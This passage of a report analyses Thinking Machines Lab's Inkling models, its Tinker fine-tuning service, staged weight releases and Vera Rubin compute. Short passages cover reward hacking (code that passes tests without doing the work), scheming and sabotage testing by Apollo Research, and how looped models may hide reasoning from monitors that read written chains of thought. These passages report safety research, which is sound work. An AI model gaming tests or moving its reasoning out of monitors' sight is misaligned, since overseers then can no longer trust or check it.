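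Bridgewater's experience shows why customizing a model might be valuable. Its investors could tell at a glance which articles mattered but struggled to explain how, which made it hard to write instructions for a model. Training on thousands of their decisions got around this. The decisions were also private, so no AI laboratory could have trained on them. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep both its data and the resulting weights, while one that gives its data to a large laboratory risks helping to build a competitor, as The Decoder noted.

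One objection to customizing models is that general models improve so fast that a customized one is soon out of date. Cognition's SWE-2 Flash, for example, came out on November 4, 2026, and a day later Thinking Machines released a new general model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1 percent on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while SWE-2 Flash scored 60.1 percent. SWE-2 Flash did better on the hard part of SWE-Bench Pro, with 89.9 percent to 86.3 percent. Their FrontierCode scores are not safe to compare, because the two companies report very different results there for the same DeepSeek model. Inkling 2 Small is about twice as large as SWE-2 Flash, so the comparison is not quite even. But in Cognition's own table, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model from Anthropic, also beats SWE-2 Flash on both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench.

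Defenders of customization can answer that a better base model helps them too. A Tinker customer can switch models by changing one line of code, then retrain on the same data, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. Customers have to do this anyway because Thinking Machines regularly retires old models. It withdrew a version of Qwen3-235B on June 12, more than two weeks before Bridgewater published its results with that model. The labeled data remains useful when the model is replaced. A customized model can also be worth having without being the best, if it makes different mistakes from other models. The best mixture of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

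This answer works much better for Bridgewater than for Cognition. Every large laboratory trains its models to write code, and a program can usually check whether the code runs, so a company that customizes a model for coding is competing with all of them. No laboratory is training a model to guess what a Bridgewater investor would find interesting. Still, a strong general model given a few hundred labeled examples in its prompt might come close to the customized model's accuracy. Bridgewater argues that newer models bring little improvement on its tasks, since GPT 5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2 and cost 43 percent more. Two releases from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Bridgewater's lead was 6.5 percentage points in June, and no later test of it appears to have been published.

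## Inkling, the models Thinking Machines trained itself

Until July 2026, Tinker's customers could only fine-tune models that other companies had trained. On July 15, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its own general model, and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. By late November it had also released Inkling-Small, Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini. The four models are the best public evidence of how well the company uses large amounts of computing power, and so of what it might do with a gigawatt.

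### Inkling's design

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 routed experts and two shared ones. For every token, a small network called the router scores the routed experts and picks six, while the two shared experts process every token. The layer then combines the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Each token uses only 2.3 percent of the routed experts but about 4.2 percent of all parameters, because it also passes through the shared experts and the attention layers.

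Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged that this part of the design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also has 256 routed experts, but it uses eight per token and has only one shared expert.

Inkling also adopts DeepSeek's method of spreading tokens evenly across the experts. Early in training, a router tends to favor a few experts, which then learn more and so are favored even more. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but the penalty interferes with the main aim of predicting text well. DeepSeek's method instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.60 and 0.58, and only one of the six places is left. If the first has been receiving too many tokens, its correction might be −0.03, which lowers its score to 0.57.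 The second, with a correction of zero, then gets the token.

The attention layers let the model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A global layer compares the new token with all the earlier ones, and a local layer compares it only with a window of recent ones. Of Inkling's 66 layers, 55 are local and 11 are global. Suppose the window is 1,000 tokens and the text is a million tokens long, the most Inkling accepts. The last token then requires about 11 million comparisons, instead of the 66 million it would require if every layer were global.

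Thinking Machines borrowed a proven design for Inkling's experts but experimented with the rest of the model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, put Inkling in the same size class as the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 and noted some less common features, including how it represents the order of tokens. Most current models use RoPE, which rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on its position. Inkling instead learns how much the distance between two tokens should matter. Thinking Machines found that this worked better than RoPE, especially on long texts. Inkling also has short convolutions, small operations that blend each token's numbers with those of its neighbors.

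### Training Inkling

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin. Pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns general patterns, used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Each token takes about three multiplications and three additions per active parameter. With 41 billion active parameters, pretraining therefore took roughly 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion operations, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, not counting the comparisons in the attention layers.

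After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions or using tools. Reinforcement learning can teach it these things only if some of its early attempts succeed. Thinking Machines therefore began Inkling's post-training with examples written by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Thinking Machines said this step used a small fraction of the computing used after pretraining. The step could still have mattered a lot, since a modest number of good examples can strongly influence how a model reasons and writes. The company trained Inkling from scratch in the sense that it didn't start from anyone else's weights.

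Most of the remaining computing went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, nearly a hundred times as many as in the company's LoRA experiments on math problems. Its score on a set of reasoning tests rose log-linearly throughout, so each tenfold increase in attempts added about the same number of points. If going from 300,000 attempts to 3 million added five points, going to 30 million would add another five, and the next five would take 300 million. The gains had not yet stopped, which is encouraging for a company about to get far more computing, but continuing them would take rapidly increasing amounts of it.

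The company also trained Inkling to work at different levels of effort. It named a level in the instructions for each attempt and subtracted a penalty from the score for every token the model wrote. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.01 points at high effort and 0.1 at low effort. A correct solution of 5,000 tokens scores 0.95 at high effort but only 0.5 at low effort, so the model learns to write less when the instructions call for low effort. During training, Inkling's written reasoning became terser and lost much of its grammar, although the company didn't directly reward that style.

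Another part of the training was meant to stop the model from guessing. On short factual questions, a reward might be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Answering would then earn 0.4 on average if the model had a 70 percent chance of being right, but lose 0.4 if the chance were 30 percent, so in that case it would do better to say it didn't know. For longer answers, one automated grader checked whether the answer covered what it should, and another searched the web to check each factual claim. Rewarding coverage alone would encourage the model to list every claim that might be relevant, true or not.

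### The interaction models

Inkling accepts audio and images partly because of an earlier project. In May 2026, Thinking Machines previewed TML-Interaction-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model for live conversation. The model works in 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen, watch and speak at the same time, according to PixelMind AI's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Unveils TML-Interaction-Small, a Full-Duplex Voice Model*. Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, it doesn't have to wait for the user to finish before it replies. It might, for example, correct a cook who is about to add the wrong ingredient.

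The company reported that the model responds in less than 0.4 seconds on a test called FD-bench, compared with 0.57 seconds for a Gemini model and 1.18 seconds for an OpenAI model. *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* predicted little near-term effect on the market because only selected partners had access.

A model that has to respond several times a second has little time for difficult problems. Thinking Machines designed Inkling largely as a slower model that works on these in the background. Like the interaction model, Inkling has no separate encoder to first convert sounds and images into a summary. It cuts images into patches of 40 by 40 pixels and audio into short slices, and processes them together with the text.

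### Inkling's results

The results below, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), support the company's admission that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Only the first five models had open weights. All scores are percentages except those for GDPval-AA, which rates professional work such as reports and spreadsheets on the Elo scale used in chess.

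| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 40.1 | 35.9 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 54.3 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 55.4 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
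| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 | 1164 | 1009 | 1514 | 1307 | 1760 | 1748 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9 | 32.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| FORTRESS (refusing harmful requests) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 54.1 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 96.0 | 82.4 |

Inkling was a solid first model but not close to the frontier. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 522 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Claude's work about 95 percent of the time. GLM 5.2, which is about as large as Inkling, was also clearly ahead in reasoning and coding, so Inkling's size doesn't explain why it fell behind. Differences in data and training methods are a likelier explanation, and more computers alone would not remove them.

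Inkling did better against Kimi K2.5, whose outputs it had learned from. It scored higher than Kimi on every test in the table, but lower on a version of Humanity's Last Exam that allows tools (46.0 percent to 50.2). It also beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's own open model, on six of the seven tests. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling matched Nemotron's performance with a third as many tokens.

Inkling came closest to the closed models in forecasting. Without web search it scored 61.1 on ForecastBench, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly below Grok 4.3 and above GPT-5.5 at 59.1. With search, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored slightly higher than Inkling. The company ran these tests on a different version of Inkling from the one it released.

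The table is reasonably trustworthy for a company's own account, since it includes many tests on which rivals beat Inkling. Thinking Machines also scored Terminal-Bench attempts as zero when Inkling had found the solution on the web. But it ran Inkling at close to maximum effort and used its own software around the model for some coding tests, while many of the rivals' scores came from the rivals themselves. Small differences between scores mean little, since the company reported Inkling's own score on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, as 74.1 percent in its announcement and 76.0 percent in the model card.

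The company has disclosed much less about its training data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the model card was much shorter than those of other American laboratories and that the separate document on training data was nearly empty. Outsiders can study Inkling's weights, but they can't judge how much of its performance comes from the choice of data.

### Inkling-Small

Inkling-Small, released on July 30, has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It roughly matches Inkling at less than a third of the size. Thinking Machines began training it later, after improving its data mixture and training methods, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). After pretraining, the company used on-policy distillation with Inkling as the teacher, then added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

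Inkling-Small scored 31.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, while Inkling scored 29.7. On SWE-Bench Verified, another test of repairing software, Inkling-Small scored more than 80 percent and Inkling scored 77.6. On GDPval-AA, Inkling-Small scored 1269 with 23,000 tokens per task, while Inkling scored 1238 with 28,600. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so Inkling-Small reached its slightly higher GDPval-AA score with less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

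Inkling-Small did worse than Inkling on tests of factual knowledge. A preview version got 20.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified, less than half of Inkling's score, probably because a smaller model has less room to store facts. It also did worse on some tasks that require many steps. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported that it trailed Inkling on agent tasks generally, while Thinking Machines reported that it matched or exceeded Inkling. The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. Inkling-Small was ahead in coding, but it scored 15.5 percent in a simulation of customer service at a bank, compared with Inkling's 23.7 percent.

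Thinking Machines had evidently learned a good deal from its first large training run. But Inkling was one of Inkling-Small's teacher models, so the smaller model isn't evidence that the computing used to train Inkling was wasted.

### Inkling 2 Small

The second generation began on November 5 with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Its best-known score is on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The firm changed the index between July and November, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Inkling 41 and Inkling-Small 40 on the old version. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 on version 5, 18 points more than Inkling-Small scored on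 that version.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Older index | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 | 41 | 41 | – |
| Inkling-Small | 276 | 12 | 40 | about 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 | 17 | – | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 | 3.4 | – | 20 |

The scores of 31 and 41 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company's models became worse. Inkling-Small, the only one of the four models with a score on both scales here, dropped from 40 to about 13 even though the model hadn't changed. One model is not enough to derive a conversion formula, so any version 5 score for Inkling would be a guess.

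The gains over Inkling-Small are large, especially on long tasks. Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 5 to 46 percent on AutomationBench-AA, from 5 to 25 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, and from 34 to 56 percent on CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics. The model also gave fewer false answers, mainly because it declined more questions. Its accuracy on factual questions rose only from 32 to 34 percent.

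Thinking Machines Lab attributed the progress to more efficient pretraining and a large, unified run of reinforcement learning, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of these, an automated grader checked both whether the code passed its tests and how the model had approached the problem. A model rewarded only for passing tests can learn to write code that passes them but does little else. The company also tested early versions with programmers under the name Fledge-Alpha.

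Part of the improvement comes from using more computing for each answer. Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small. Because it also has more active parameters, it does nearly six times as much arithmetic per task. The cost per task rose by about the same factor, from $0.20 to $1.18. That is still much cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gets the same index score for $7.77 per task. But a customer with simple tasks might do better with the older model.

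The new model also has drawbacks. PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026) reports that it no longer accepts audio and has a separate encoder for images. This makes it a poorer fit than Inkling for the background role in the interaction system. Its tokenizer is also different and uses about 31 percent more tokens than Inkling-Small's for the same Korean text, which matters to customers who pay by the token.

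Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company published the weights. Chinese models still outscored it on several tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, did better on FrontierCode and DeepSWE. On PMPP-Hard, a set of 69 problems about speeding up GPU programs, Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, DeepSeek's model 55 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63. Four months after its first model, Thinking Machines was much closer to the leaders among open models, but the best closed models remained well ahead.

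### Inkling 2 Mini

Inkling 2 Mini, released on November 20, is small enough to run on a good laptop. It has 26.4 billion parameters but takes up only about 20 gigabytes of memory, partly because it stores most of its weights in Nvidia's 4-bit format. During a flight, Thinking Machines staff had it build a playable flight simulator on a MacBook without an internet connection.

The model is a looped transformer, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once. Twelve of its 24 layers run three times for every token, so each token goes through the equivalent of 48 layers. The extra passes take time but no extra memory for weights. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) compared the effect to having more parameters. The comparison holds for reasoning but not for knowledge, because repeating layers can't supply facts that the weights don't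 contain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reported that extra passes improved a research version's scores on long texts but not on factual questions.

Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2 percent of the tasks on DeepSWE, the highest score among open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports a score of 20 on version 5 of the index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling 2 Mini took 9 minutes and cost $0.59 per task, while Qwen took 38 minutes and cost $3.53. For people who don't need to run a model themselves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is cheaper, at $0.15 per task, and scored 28. Luna is also far cheaper than Inkling 2 Small and scored only three points lower.

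Looping could make a model harder to supervise. People and monitoring software often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, and a looped model can do more of that reasoning internally. Thinking Machines measured this with a research version that can run different numbers of loops. When the model wrote no reasoning, it could do tasks that take a person about 16 seconds with one pass, and tasks that take a person 37 seconds with three passes. With more passes, its written reasoning became shorter but remained readable, and it was no more likely to sabotage its tasks. The effect is small in a model of this size, but it could matter more in a larger looped model.

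### Releasing the weights in stages

A company can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so Inkling's good score on FORTRESS offers little lasting protection. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed widening access in stages. A model might first be available to a few users over the internet, then to the public under monitoring, then for fine-tuning on Tinker, and finally as a download. Until the last stage, the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

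Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable people. FAR.AI tested whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get out of them. The company says neither the outside tests nor its own experiments showed a significant danger beyond that of existing open-weight models.

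Comparing a model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, because withholding Inkling would protect nobody from an equally capable model that is already public. It works less well as a general rule. If danger could be measured, and five developers in turn each released a model 5 percent more dangerous than the last, each could fairly call its own contribution small, but the fifth model would be 28 percent more dangerous than the model that preceded the first. Thinking Machines partly accepts this point, writing that matching existing models is not sufficient for a release and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. But it had not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, or what should stop it.

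Inkling 2 Small was the first model to launch under the policy. At first it was available only through Tinker, and customers who fine-tuned it could not yet download the results. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside testing. A week is enough time to finish the tests and cancel the release if the results are bad, but it gives defenders hardly any time to find and fix weaknesses the model might expose. The company published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, a much weaker model, on the first day.

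## What one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems contains

Thinking Machines Lab trained its first Inkling models on the GB300 NVL72, a rack from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. The lab's one gigawatt of systems is to consist of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, the successor to the GB300 NVL72. Both racks have 72 GPUs and the same amount of GPU memory, but the Vera Rubin rack is much faster and can draw about 60 percent more power.

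### The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

The Vera Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's current specifications. Most of the other figures are per-chip numbers from *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi, multiplied by the number of chips in a rack. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 Blackwell Ultra | 72 Rubin |
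| CPUs | 36 Grace (2,592 cores) | 36 Vera (3,168 cores) |
| GPU memory | 20.7 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Speed of GPU memory | about 580 terabytes per second | 1,400 terabytes per second |
| CPU memory | about 17 terabytes | up to 54 terabytes |
| Links between GPUs | about 130 terabytes per second | 216 terabytes per second |
| Arithmetic in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format | about 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
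| Maximum rated power | about 142 kilowatts | 227 kilowatts |

Memory size determines which models fit. Inkling's 975 billion weights take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. One Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven of them, and a rack could hold ten copies.

Memory speed limits how fast a model can answer. To write each token, the GPUs have to read all the active weights, which takes far longer than the arithmetic when the model is answering a single user. Inkling's active weights come to 82 gigabytes. Seven Rubin GPUs sharing the work evenly would read them in about 0.6 milliseconds, and seven of the older GPUs would take about 1.5 milliseconds.

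NVLink connects each GPU to the other 71 in its rack through switches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, this lets the 72 GPUs behave like a single accelerator. Inkling sends each token to six routed experts per layer, which may be on six different GPUs, and the next layer can't start until all six have returned their results. NVLink gives each GPU 3 terabytes per second for this traffic. The network between racks gives it only 0.45 terabytes per second, so engineers try to keep the busiest traffic inside one rack.

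The CPUs prepare data and run the ordinary programs that AI agents use. Their memory can also hold a model's intermediate results from long conversations when GPU memory is full. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a January analysis, lists this as a benefit of the connection between CPU and GPU, which is twice as fast as in GB300, and lists storing large datasets as the benefit of the larger CPU memory.

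Nvidia has lowered some of the rack's specifications since announcing it. It originally aimed for a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second per GPU. In February 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to reach this and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20. Nvidia now lists 19.2. It has also reduced the speed of NVLink from 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU to 3. Compared with GB300, the memory is now about 2.4 times as fast, down from 2.7, and the links are 1.7 times as fast, down from 2.

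Nvidia raised the power limit for each GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to compete better with AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. At that limit, the rack's 72 GPUs draw 166 kilowatts, nearly three quarters of its maximum.

A rack running at 227 kilowatts gives off as much heat as 150 household space heaters. Liquid carries the heat away, and it can enter the rack at 45°C (113°F). Outdoor air is usually cooler than that, so many sites can cool the liquid without chillers for much of the year. According to Nvidia's planning guide, a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest weeks, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. According to Nvidia, the busbar, the metal bar that distributes electricity within the rack, is also liquid-cooled, and the rack has 20 times more energy storage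 to keep its power draw steady. This matters in training because thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating at the same moment.

### From racks to a gigawatt

Nvidia and Thinking Machines haven't said how many racks their gigawatt includes, but figures from another Nvidia project allow an estimate. In July, Nvidia (2026) announced a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of data center capacity for Noetra, a company building AI models for robots and factories with the Japanese government's support. James (2026) put the number of racks at 382, or about 366 kilowatts per rack. At that ratio, a gigawatt would power roughly 2,700 racks with 196,000 GPUs.

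The 366 kilowatts are 61 percent more than a rack's own maximum. If cooling and electrical losses add 25 percent, each rack needs 284 kilowatts. The other 82 kilowatts, approximately, probably go to network switches, storage and servers without GPUs, or remain in reserve for equipment failures and later growth. According to Nvidia's announcement, the site will expand, so Noetra may not use all of its 140 megawatts at first.

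Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Basis of the estimate | Kilowatts per rack | Racks per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra's site | 366 | 2,700 | 196,000 |
| Supermicro's standard design | 313 | 3,200 | 230,000 |
| Racks alone, at maximum power | 227 | 4,400 | 317,000 |
| Nvidia's design with power management | 180 | 5,600 | 400,000 |

*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, describes a design with 16 racks in each 5-megawatt block, which a customer can repeat up to a gigawatt. The third estimate applies if the companies' gigawatt covers only the computers and someone else supplies the power for cooling.

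Nvidia gives a figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts. That leaves 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, barely more than the 2.3 kilowatts the GPU alone can draw. The design works only because the racks rarely all need full power at once. Software called MaxLPS monitors how much power each group of racks is using and moves spare power to the others. Nvidia says this allows up to 40 percent more GPUs on a site. If the 40,000 include that whole gain, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 28,600 without it, or 286,000 per gigawatt.

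MaxLPS suits serving because customers' demand rises and falls at different times. A large training run keeps all its GPUs busy at the same time, and Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less power to share. Thinking Machines wants to do both training and serving, so 400,000 GPUs is optimistic. Between 196,000 and 317,000 is more likely, depending mainly on what the gigawatt covers.

### How quickly a gigawatt could train Inkling

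Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. How long that takes depends on the precision of the numbers, since a GPU works faster with shorter ones. In 8-bit formats, a Rubin GPU can do up to 17.5 petaflops, so 196,000 of them can do

196,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations per second

GPUs never reach this limit in practice, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieved 30 percent of it, or about 1.0 × 10²¹ operations per second, Inkling's pretraining would take about three hours. It would take 13 hours with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but much slower on this chip, and an hour and a half with NVFP4.

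Nobody could train Inkling in three hours, because each training step has to wait for the previous one to update the weights. If each step processes a batch of 50 million tokens, Inkling's 45 trillion tokens take 900,000 steps. Finishing in three hours would require a step every 12 milliseconds. In that time each GPU would have to process about 255 tokens, pass them through all 66 layers and back, and combine its results with those of 196,000 others. At a more realistic two seconds per step, the run would take three weeks, however many GPUs the company added. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token.

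Breakdowns would also slow a run of this size. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, one of the 196,000 would fail about every 13 minutes. After each failure, the software has to replace the GPU and often return to the last saved copy of the model. The three-hour estimate also excludes the comparisons in the attention layers, post-training and all the experiments that come before a final run.

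A company with a gigawatt would be more likely to train a larger model. Training one with ten times Inkling's active parameters on ten times as much text would take 100 times as many operations, a run few companies could attempt. At the same 30 percent, the run would take 12.5 days on the full gigawatt, or 25 days on half of it.

It could also run many smaller experiments. An Inkling-sized pretraining run on 2 percent of the GPUs, about 3,900, would take roughly six days, and 50 such runs could happen at the same time. This may be the more valuable use for Thinking Machines, because finding improvements like those behind Inkling-Small requires trying many things.

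### Nvidia's efficiency claims

The value of a gigawatt depends on how much work the racks do per watt. On paper, the improvement over GB300 is modest. The new rack does 2.3 times as much NVFP4 arithmetic with 1.6 times the power, or about one and a half times as much per watt. The January analysis put the gain in arithmetic per GPU at 1.6 to 5 times, depending on the number format. At the low end, arithmetic per watt would not improve.

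The companies claim far larger gains for real models. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, reported that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack when running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. CoreWeave ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in a high number. SemiAnalysis had not verified the measurements, and found that Rubin's lead was smaller against some baselines than others. Nvidia also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 with another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for requests with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. GB200 racks are from an earlier generation than the ones Thinking Machines used for Inkling.

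On August 24 Nvidia raised the claim to "up to 30x", this time against GB300. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. Nvidia describes AgentX as a replay of recorded coding sessions, in which an agent keeps adding to its context, calls tools and starts other agents. This is closer to how people now use models than short questions are. But Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results when Nvidia published them.

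The words "up to" also matter, because a rack can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and the advantage of a new rack depends on the speed chosen. Suppose that at 50 tokens per second for each user, an old rack can serve 1,000 people and a new one 4,000. At 200 tokens per second, the old rack might serve only 10 people and the new one 300. The new rack would then serve four times as many people at the lower speed and thirty times as many at the higher one. A company whose customers don't need such fast answers won't see the larger gain.

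MLPerf, an industry benchmark, gives much smaller numbers. In the September 2026 round, Vera Rubin had up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Because Vera Rubin also has a higher rated power, that is about 2.3 times the throughput per watt. Nvidia ran these tests too, but other companies can compare their own systems under the same rules.

The gain was smaller still for DeepSeek R1, the model in CoreWeave's test. Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens per second on 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 on 288 GB300-generation GPUs. Per GPU, that is about 16,400 against 9,400, or 1.75 times as many. Adjusting for the increase in rated power reduces the gain to about 1.1 times per watt, far below ten times. This calculation is rough, since either system may have run below its maximum power, and Nvidia has had years to tune its software for Blackwell but only months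 for Rubin.

Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month, using a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 would need. Each Vera Rubin GPU draws considerably more power, so electricity use would fall by much less than a factor of four.

Thinking Machines can expect the biggest improvement when it serves agents with long contexts and users who want quick answers. For training and bulk work, it would be wise to plan on a gigawatt of Vera Rubin doing only perhaps two or three times as much as a gigawatt of GB300.

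### Production and deliveries

CoreWeave had the first complete rack running in early June 2026. Reports of manufacturing problems followed, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected them at an event in Tokyo on July 15 (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). The delay to 2028 reported in headlines that month affects a different product, the larger Kyber rack for the later Rubin Ultra chips (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

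Huang appears to have been mostly right, judging by the sales figures. On November 17 Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said it was "off to an explosive start". It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue for the period.

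However, supply is tighter than some analysts had expected. In late November the investment bank Nomura cut its estimate for 2026 by 19 percent, to 1.63 million Rubin and Rubin Ultra units, and moved more of the expected deliveries into 2027. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* gives production constraints as one reason. If a unit is one GPU, the new estimate is enough for about 22,600 racks, and the 2,700 racks in a gigawatt would be 12 percent of them.

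Racks should be easier to get in 2027, when Nomura expects a supply of 75,000 NVL72 racks. Thinking Machines' 2,700 would be less than 4 percent of that total, and the company doesn't need them all at once. A shortage is unlikely to prevent a small first deployment in early 2027, but it could slow the rest if Nvidia fills larger customers' orders first.

### Other laboratories' capacity

A gigawatt is about seven times the capacity of Noetra's site, which Nvidia presents as national infrastructure for Japan, but it is much less remarkable among the largest AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 in 2024 and 0.2 in 2023. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that a deal for Google's chips would add well over a gigawatt to its capacity in 2026.

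These figures are about a year old, and both companies have kept building. If OpenAI's capacity tripled again in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it would now have nearly 6 gigawatts. That is an extrapolation, but OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which suggests it plans to go well beyond 6 gigawatts. By the time Thinking Machines is running its full gigawatt, the leading companies may have ten times as much.

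OpenAI's lead in training capacity could be smaller than its lead in total capacity. OpenAI must use much of its computing to serve ChatGPT users, while Thinking Machines has few customers so far. If OpenAI had 6 gigawatts and used a third for training and research, and Thinking Machines used four fifths of its one gigawatt for the same work, OpenAI would have two and a half times as much training and research capacity instead of six times. Some of OpenAI's capacity also consists of older chips that do less work per watt. But a laboratory with few customers has little revenue to pay for its machines, so Thinking Machines could keep using such a large share for training and research only as long as its investors were willing to fund it.

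## Training and serving software built for Nvidia hardware

The March 2026 agreement between Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab included joint work on training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Engineers who design software for one maker's hardware choose number formats that its chips multiply quickly and divide the model to suit the links between the chips. They also write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Neither company appears to have released anything labeled as a product of this work, but the public software for running Inkling gives a good idea of what the work involves.

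### Four-bit weights

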